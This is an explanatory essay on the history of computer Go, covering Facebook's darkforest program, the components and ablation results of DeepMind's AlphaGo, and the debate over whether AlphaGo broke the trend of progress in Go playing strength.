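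The KGS rank is a better measure of what search added. darkfmcts3 combined darkfores2 with a search of 75,000 rollouts per move, which took 13 seconds on 44 GPUs. It considered three candidates for the first 140 moves and five after that. It was ranked 5 dan, two ranks above darkfores2 without search, and won one of two games against a Korean 6 dan professional who gave it four handicap stones. It was close to the best programs but did not surpass them, since Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS almost two years earlier.

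In the KGS tournament of 10 January 2016, darkfmcts3, running on 64 GPUs with 110,000 rollouts, came third of eight with five wins in seven games. Zen and a Korean program, DolBaram, each won six. According to the organiser's report, *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), darkfmcts3 lost on time to Zen in a winning position and to DolBaram in a probably losing one. Tian and Zhu blamed a time-management bug for the loss to Zen and wrote that the program would otherwise have come first. But beating Zen would only have tied it on six wins with DolBaram, which had beaten it.

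### Local fights, ladders and ko

The raw networks were good at whole-board play but made basic mistakes in local fights. They sometimes lost capturing races, in which two groups can each survive only by capturing the other. They also failed to give groups two eyes, the separate enclosed spaces that make a group impossible to capture. They occasionally lost stones in ladders, which Tian and Zhu thought was because ladders are rare in real games. This is plausible, since strong players see how a ladder will end and seldom play it out. Tian and Zhu added a small search module to read ladders, which restored some of the lookahead they had removed from the input.

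In his later article *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016), Tian compares the raw network to a strong player making moves without thinking. In particular, the network often ranked capturing in a ko first, even when little was at stake. An opponent could exploit this by starting a small ko elsewhere to save a large group.

Search corrected many of these errors, but only if the right move was among the three or five candidates. Tian gives an example from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Lee's famous 78th move in the fourth game ranked 31st in darkforest's network, so darkfmcts3 would never have considered it. AlphaGo's search had no such fixed limit.

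The rollouts were another weakness, because one wrong move in a life-or-death fight can reverse the result of a simulated game. Tian discussed the problem with the developers of Zen and Crazy Stone in March 2016. Both had spent years collecting hand-written rules for such fights and knew of no good way to learn them from game records. Hideki Kato's 2014 complaint that search programs needed more accurate simulations therefore still applied.

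### Reception and the 2016 UEC Cup

Go programmers were wary when Facebook announced the project in early November 2015. Petr Baudiš wrote on the Computer-go mailing list that the presentation set off his "hype alerts", and asked how strong the program was. Nick Wedd guessed that it was the darkforest already playing on KGS. Rémi Coulom confirmed this three weeks later in *Facebook Go AI* (2015) by posting the abstract of the new paper.

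The raw network impressed Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, but the version with search did not. In *Go at Facebook* (2015) he argued that pattern recognition suits shallow problems, whereas Go needs deep lookahead, and that evaluating one position with the network took as long as about 3,000 rollouts. The figures in the revised paper imply that this is roughly the time needed to evaluate a batch of 128 positions. Kierulf thought that Facebook and Google were no threat to Zen and Crazy Stone while they pursued general methods, but that things would get interesting if either company focused on Go.

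Harald Korneliussen, a self-described amateur, raised a more theoretical objection on the mailing list. He argued that training penalises a network heavily for giving an expert's move too little probability, but only lightly for giving a terrible move some probability, though the second mistake does more harm in a game. This matters less for a network that always plays its first choice, because a bad move with a small probability is never played.

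By March 2016 deep networks were common among the leading programs. At the UEC Cup, an annual computer Go tournament in Japan, darkforest finished the first day eighth of 32, with five wins and two losses. *UEC cup 1st day result* (Yamashita, 2016) reported that all of the top eight except perhaps DolBaram used a convolutional network. Tian attributed this partly to darkforest's success on KGS. Other influences also contributed. Aya was already using a twelve-layer network in January, and the developers of CGI, which won all seven of its first-day games, had started on theirs in December, before they could read about AlphaGo.

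On the second day darkforest reached the final and lost to Zen. Both programs then played Kobayashi Koichi, a 9 dan professional, with three handicap stones. *Densei matches*, a record of these annual games, shows that darkforest resigned and Zen won by four and a half points. Uberdude, a British 4 dan, compared the results with those of earlier years in the forum thread *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p* (2016). In each year from 2013 to 2015, one program had beaten a professional with four stones, so Zen's win with three roughly continued the old pace of improvement. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol without a handicap a week before the Kobayashi games.

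Even this result doesn't show purely what programmers could do without AlphaGo, because Tian had been trying out the rollout method from the AlphaGo paper in February and March, though his version did not play as well as DeepMind's. He also noted that darkforest was one researcher's exploratory project and had taken eight or nine months, only three or four of them intensive. AlphaGo's team was larger, had worked for 18 months, and included several people with years of experience in computer Go.

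Facebook released darkforest's engine and trained networks in 2016, followed by the training code. Researchers in Taiwan and Japan soon used the program to estimate who was winning in human and computer games, as Lee, Kao and colleagues (2017) describe in *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go*. Tian's next major Go program, which Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, took a different approach by reproducing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's later program that learned to play without human games.

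## What AlphaGo took from this work and what it added

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui on 5–9 October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016. Tian and Zhu posted their paper on darkforest in November 2015, and its raw network had been playing on KGS since August. AlphaGo was already well advanced by August, since Tian credits its team with 18 months of work, which would have begun around autumn 2014. Darkforest therefore ran in parallel with AlphaGo, and the only deep networks that came before AlphaGo were those of December 2014.

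Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver, who wrote one of the earlier papers, are all among the AlphaGo paper's twenty authors. So is Thore Graepel, who had worked on Stern and colleagues' pattern predictor in 2006. In hindsight, the paper by Maddison and colleagues looks more like an early public report of DeepMind's own work than an outside precursor.

### The policy network

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57.0% of expert moves in KGS games, compared with 44.4% for "other research groups", which is Clark and Storkey's figure. The wording is accurate, but it leaves out the 55.2% that four of the paper's own authors had already published. The gain was 1.8 percentage points over that earlier result and 12.6 over Clark and Storkey's.

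In matches, AlphaGo used a smaller, faster network than the one that reached 57.0% accuracy. The 57.0% network had 256 filters per layer, averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board, and took 55 milliseconds per evaluation. The match network had 192 filters per layer, used one orientation at a time, and took 4.8 milliseconds. Its accuracy was 55.4%, almost the same as in 2014. When DeepMind put the slower network into AlphaGo's search, it won only 5% of games against the match version because the search could use it much less often.

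The results of raw networks against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts a move suggest faster progress:

| Raw network | Training | Wins against Pachi |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | expert moves | 11.0% |
| darkfores2 | expert moves | 72.6% |
| AlphaGo's strongest policy network | expert moves, then self-play | 85% |

The first step is about 530 Elo points and the second about 130. But the groups used different versions of Pachi, and this seems to matter a lot. Before self-play, AlphaGo's policy network won 55% of games against Pachi set to 400,000 rollouts, with five seconds a move. That would put it about 400 points above the 2014 network, which had nearly the same accuracy and faced only 100,000 rollouts. Extra filters and tactical inputs might explain some of the gap, and Pachi was probably also an easier opponent in the later tests.

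Tian thought that training darkforest's network to predict three moves had made it about as good as the network AlphaGo got from self-play. The table shows it somewhat lower, but still suggests that by early 2016 Facebook could match or beat the network AlphaGo used to propose moves.

### Learning from self-play

Training on expert moves does not reward winning, so DeepMind gave its policy network a further stage of training in which it played against earlier versions of itself. The adjustment resembles the one used for expert moves, except that the network learns from its own moves and the result of the game sets the direction:

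change in weights ∝ z · (gradient of ln p(a))

Here p(a) is the probability the network gave to the move it played, and z is +1 if that player won the game and −1 if it lost. One game is weak evidence about a move, because losers play good moves too. Over many games, winners play good moves more often than losers do, so the probabilities of those moves rise. DeepMind ran 10,000 batches of 128 games, about 1.3 million in all, in one day on 50 GPUs. For each batch, it picked a random earlier version of the network as the opponent, so that the network did not learn to beat only its latest version. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one it had started from.

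DeepMind nevertheless left the stronger network out of the search because the version trained only on expert moves worked better there. Silver and colleagues write that this was presumably because humans choose a diverse range of promising moves, while self-play training favours a single best move. The network that proposed AlphaGo's moves was therefore a direct successor to the 2014 network.

DeepMind used the self-play network mainly to generate training data for the value network, which estimates the winner from a position alone. When DeepMind trained a value network on positions and results from human games on KGS, it memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions differ by a single stone and share one result, so a game of 200 moves provides far fewer than 200 independent examples.

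DeepMind's solution was to generate 30 million games and take one position from each:

1. The program picks a random move number, up to 450.
2. The network trained on expert moves plays both sides until just before that move.
3. The program plays one legal move at random, which adds variety.
4. The stronger self-play network finishes the game for both sides.
5. The program stores the position after the random move, together with the final result.

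Training on these positions reduced the error on new positions to 0.234, compared with 0.226 on the training set. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts played by the self-play network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

The value network was the part of AlphaGo that surprised Go programmers. In *Game Over*, the mailing-list thread about the announcement, Coulom (2016) called it the paper's most original idea. Hideki Kato replied that he had once imagined such a network but had not thought anyone could train it in practice. Brian Sheppard knew of earlier attempts to evaluate the whole board but had never seen one that made him confident it would work inside MCTS. Earlier convolutional networks for evaluation had reached only a weak kyu level on small boards. Tian adds that at Facebook, training a value network from scratch hardly worked, and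 that its early layers had to start from the weights of a policy network. Move prediction therefore also contributed to the value network. At DeepMind, a move-prediction network played the opening moves of the training games and was the starting point for the network that finished them.

Later work made expert moves unnecessary. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, which Tian had expected in May 2016 to be extremely hard. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. For networks trained this way, better prediction had usually meant better play. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training and also surpassed human players.

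### A search that could revisit unlikely moves

AlphaGo's search kept the asynchronous design of Maddison and colleagues. A simple pattern-based predictor supplied temporary probabilities until the policy network returned its own. DeepMind evaluated positions one at a time instead of in batches, and ran the policy network only on positions the search had reached about 40 times.

The network's probabilities entered through a selection rule called PUCT, a variant of a method that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. The search picks the move with the highest value of Q(a) + u(a), where Q(a) is the average result so far, from −1 for certain loss to +1 for certain victory, and

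u(a) = c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N and N(a) are visit counts as in UCT, and AlphaGo set c to 5.

Suppose the search has visited a position 10,000 times, so that √N is 100. A move with a probability of 0.5 and 5,000 visits gets a bonus of 5 × 0.5 × 100 / 5,001, or about 0.05. A move with a probability of 0.02 and no visits gets 5 × 0.02 × 100 / 1 = 10. No difference in Q can outweigh that, so the search must try the unlikely move. If its results are 0.2 worse than the first move's, its advantage is gone after about 39 visits, when its bonus has fallen to 0.25. If its results are better, the search keeps visiting it.

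Darkfmcts3, which searched only three or five moves in each position, would almost certainly have excluded the unlikely move permanently. But AlphaGo could still neglect a move to which its network gave a very low probability, because a move with a probability of 0.0001 would have a bonus of only 0.05 even with no visits. Tian suspects that this happened with Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game.

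AlphaGo evaluated the position at the end of each path by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout.

### What each component was worth

Silver and colleagues tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed in a tournament, running each on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and allowing five seconds a move. The tournament also included commercial versions of Crazy Stone and Zen, both ranked 6 dan on the KGS server.

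| Program | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | no | no | yes | 1457 |
| AlphaGo, no search | yes | no | no | 1517 |
| AlphaGo | no | yes | no | 1655 |
| Zen | – | – | yes | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | – | – | yes | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| AlphaGo | yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| AlphaGo | yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| AlphaGo, complete | yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
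| AlphaGo, many machines | yes | yes | yes | 3140 |

The AlphaGo version with a policy network and rollouts but no value network is the most informative for this comparison, because it has the same ingredients as the combined program of 2014 and darkfmcts3. It was rated 487 points above Crazy Stone. That is about half the 961-point lead of the complete single-machine program, and about 40% of the 1,211-point lead of the distributed version that played Fan Hui. These shares are calculated from the published ratings, and DeepMind did not calculate them itself.

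Individual results support the ratings. Without its value network, AlphaGo won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone. It won 53% when Crazy Stone received four handicap stones, though DeepMind's scoring made the stones worth slightly less than usual. Tian rates the version without the value network at 7 to 8 dan amateur and calls the value network the finishing touch that brought AlphaGo to professional level.

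How much each network adds depends on the order in which they are added. Starting from rollouts alone, the policy network adds 959 points, and the value network then adds 474. In the opposite order, the value network adds 620 and the policy network 813. The policy network contributes more in both cases, but neither accounts for AlphaGo's strength alone. The base program was also strong. Tian was impressed that AlphaGo played at about 3 dan without a deep network, which he thought would normally take years of work, and he pointed to Huang's long experience with Go programs.

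The rollouts are another example of how prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to playing strength. AlphaGo's fast rollout policy predicted 24.2% of expert moves and took two microseconds per move. Tian's imitation of it predicted about 30% at six or seven microseconds per move, but darkforest with these rollouts did not reach AlphaGo's level.

### How much was hardware?

The complete program needed a lot of computing power. With 40 search threads and one GPU, its rating was 2181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone. The rating rose to 2738 with two GPUs, 2850 with four and 2890 with eight. The large gain from the second GPU probably means that the 40 threads were waiting for the first one, so a program tuned for one GPU might have lost less. The gains from using more than one machine were modest. The distributed version, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, was rated 250 points above the eight-GPU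 version, and adding another 718 CPUs and 104 GPUs raised the rating by only 28 points.

Hardware does not explain why AlphaGo was so much stronger than darkforest. Darkfmcts3 reached its 5 dan rank with 44 GPUs and 13 seconds a move, while AlphaGo approached Fan Hui's rating of 2908 with 8 GPUs and 5 seconds a move, though the GPUs may not have been equally fast.

### Was AlphaGo a break in the trend?

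Forecasts published before the match disagreed. Coulom told *Wired* in 2014 that a program might need ten years to win without a handicap, though he disliked making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, from the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. But Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was almost right. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who led work on computer poker, said it would take five years at most. Nobody had surveyed experts systematically, so the AlphaGo paper's claim that people believed the feat was at least a decade away reflects some prominent opinions rather than a measured consensus.

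AlphaGo later became a test case in a dispute about how suddenly AI might advance. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects abrupt jumps, argues that AlphaGo contained very little new technology but "broke trends on Go performance". He says that it had all kinds of technical precursors, but that they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. More generally, he argues that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas need not have 95% of the ability.

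Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more gradual progress, gave his interpretation a week later in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. By his account, programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and were at 4 to 5 dan in 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four years later was four or five stones stronger than the 2012 programs, with one stone due to hardware, which is close to the old rate. He also argues that little had been invested in Go before, so a well-funded team could improve quickly.

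Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones because he suspected that someone had found a measure that made past progress look predictable. Christiano answered that he used "stone" only to mean a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014.

The starting date is a more serious problem. DeepMind measured AlphaGo against the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, not a program from 2012, so the gap of four to five stones is between programs of the same year. Christiano's figure looks like steady progress because public programs had nearly stalled. Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, and the best rank four years later was 6 dan. If programs had kept gaining a dan a year, they would have reached about 9 dan in 2015, or roughly 2620 on DeepMind's scale. AlphaGo was 270 points above that on one machine and 520 on many, which makes it one to two years early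 by the long trend and four to five years early compared with public programs.

Even the long-term trend in program strength is uncertain. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, plots games between programs and humans since 1989, with the caveats that the players' ranks come from different systems and that the hardware ranges from two-core laptops in November 2014 to AlphaGo's cluster in October 2015.

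Darkforest is a good test of both positions because it shows what a capable researcher outside DeepMind could build from public ideas. By January 2016 darkfmcts3 combined a strong policy network with rollouts and search, yet it was 5 dan, no better than the programs of 2014, which favours Yudkowsky's position. Raw networks had improved from about 5 kyu to 3 dan in little over a year, but the best complete programs had barely improved. The clearest public sign of a rise was an experimental version of Zen with a neural network, which briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui but before that result was public.

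The component tests support Christiano's view more. Without its value network, AlphaGo was about two dan stronger than Crazy Stone, which would make an intermediate step between the old programs and a professional. Tian guessed that DeepMind had finished the value network last. If so, the team would have seen AlphaGo play at roughly this level during development, although the public saw only the finished program.

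Christiano thinks that AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead of schedule. He puts it about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012, or 16 years of progress at 200 points a year. After allowing for hardware and inflated ratings from self-play, his best guess is that it came about ten years early. The allowance for inflation seems justified. Tian notes that DeepMind's internal rating of 4500 for the version that played Lee Sedol implied a win rate of at least 99%, yet Lee won a game.

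Ten years is the threshold for a "moderate" discontinuity in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases in which technology may have advanced abruptly beyond its past trend. The investigation found no jump that large in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, but it has no completed case study of Go. On a separate page, Grace estimates that Go programs took about 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, which she dates to AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. That estimate is compatible with a sharp rise near the end of the period.

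The effort behind AlphaGo helps explain such a rise, but a forecaster could have taken it into account only by knowing about it. The paper by Maddison and colleagues had shown part of that effort, and Silver's remark about what the team could release suggested there was more. But outsiders could not have known that it would include a working value network.
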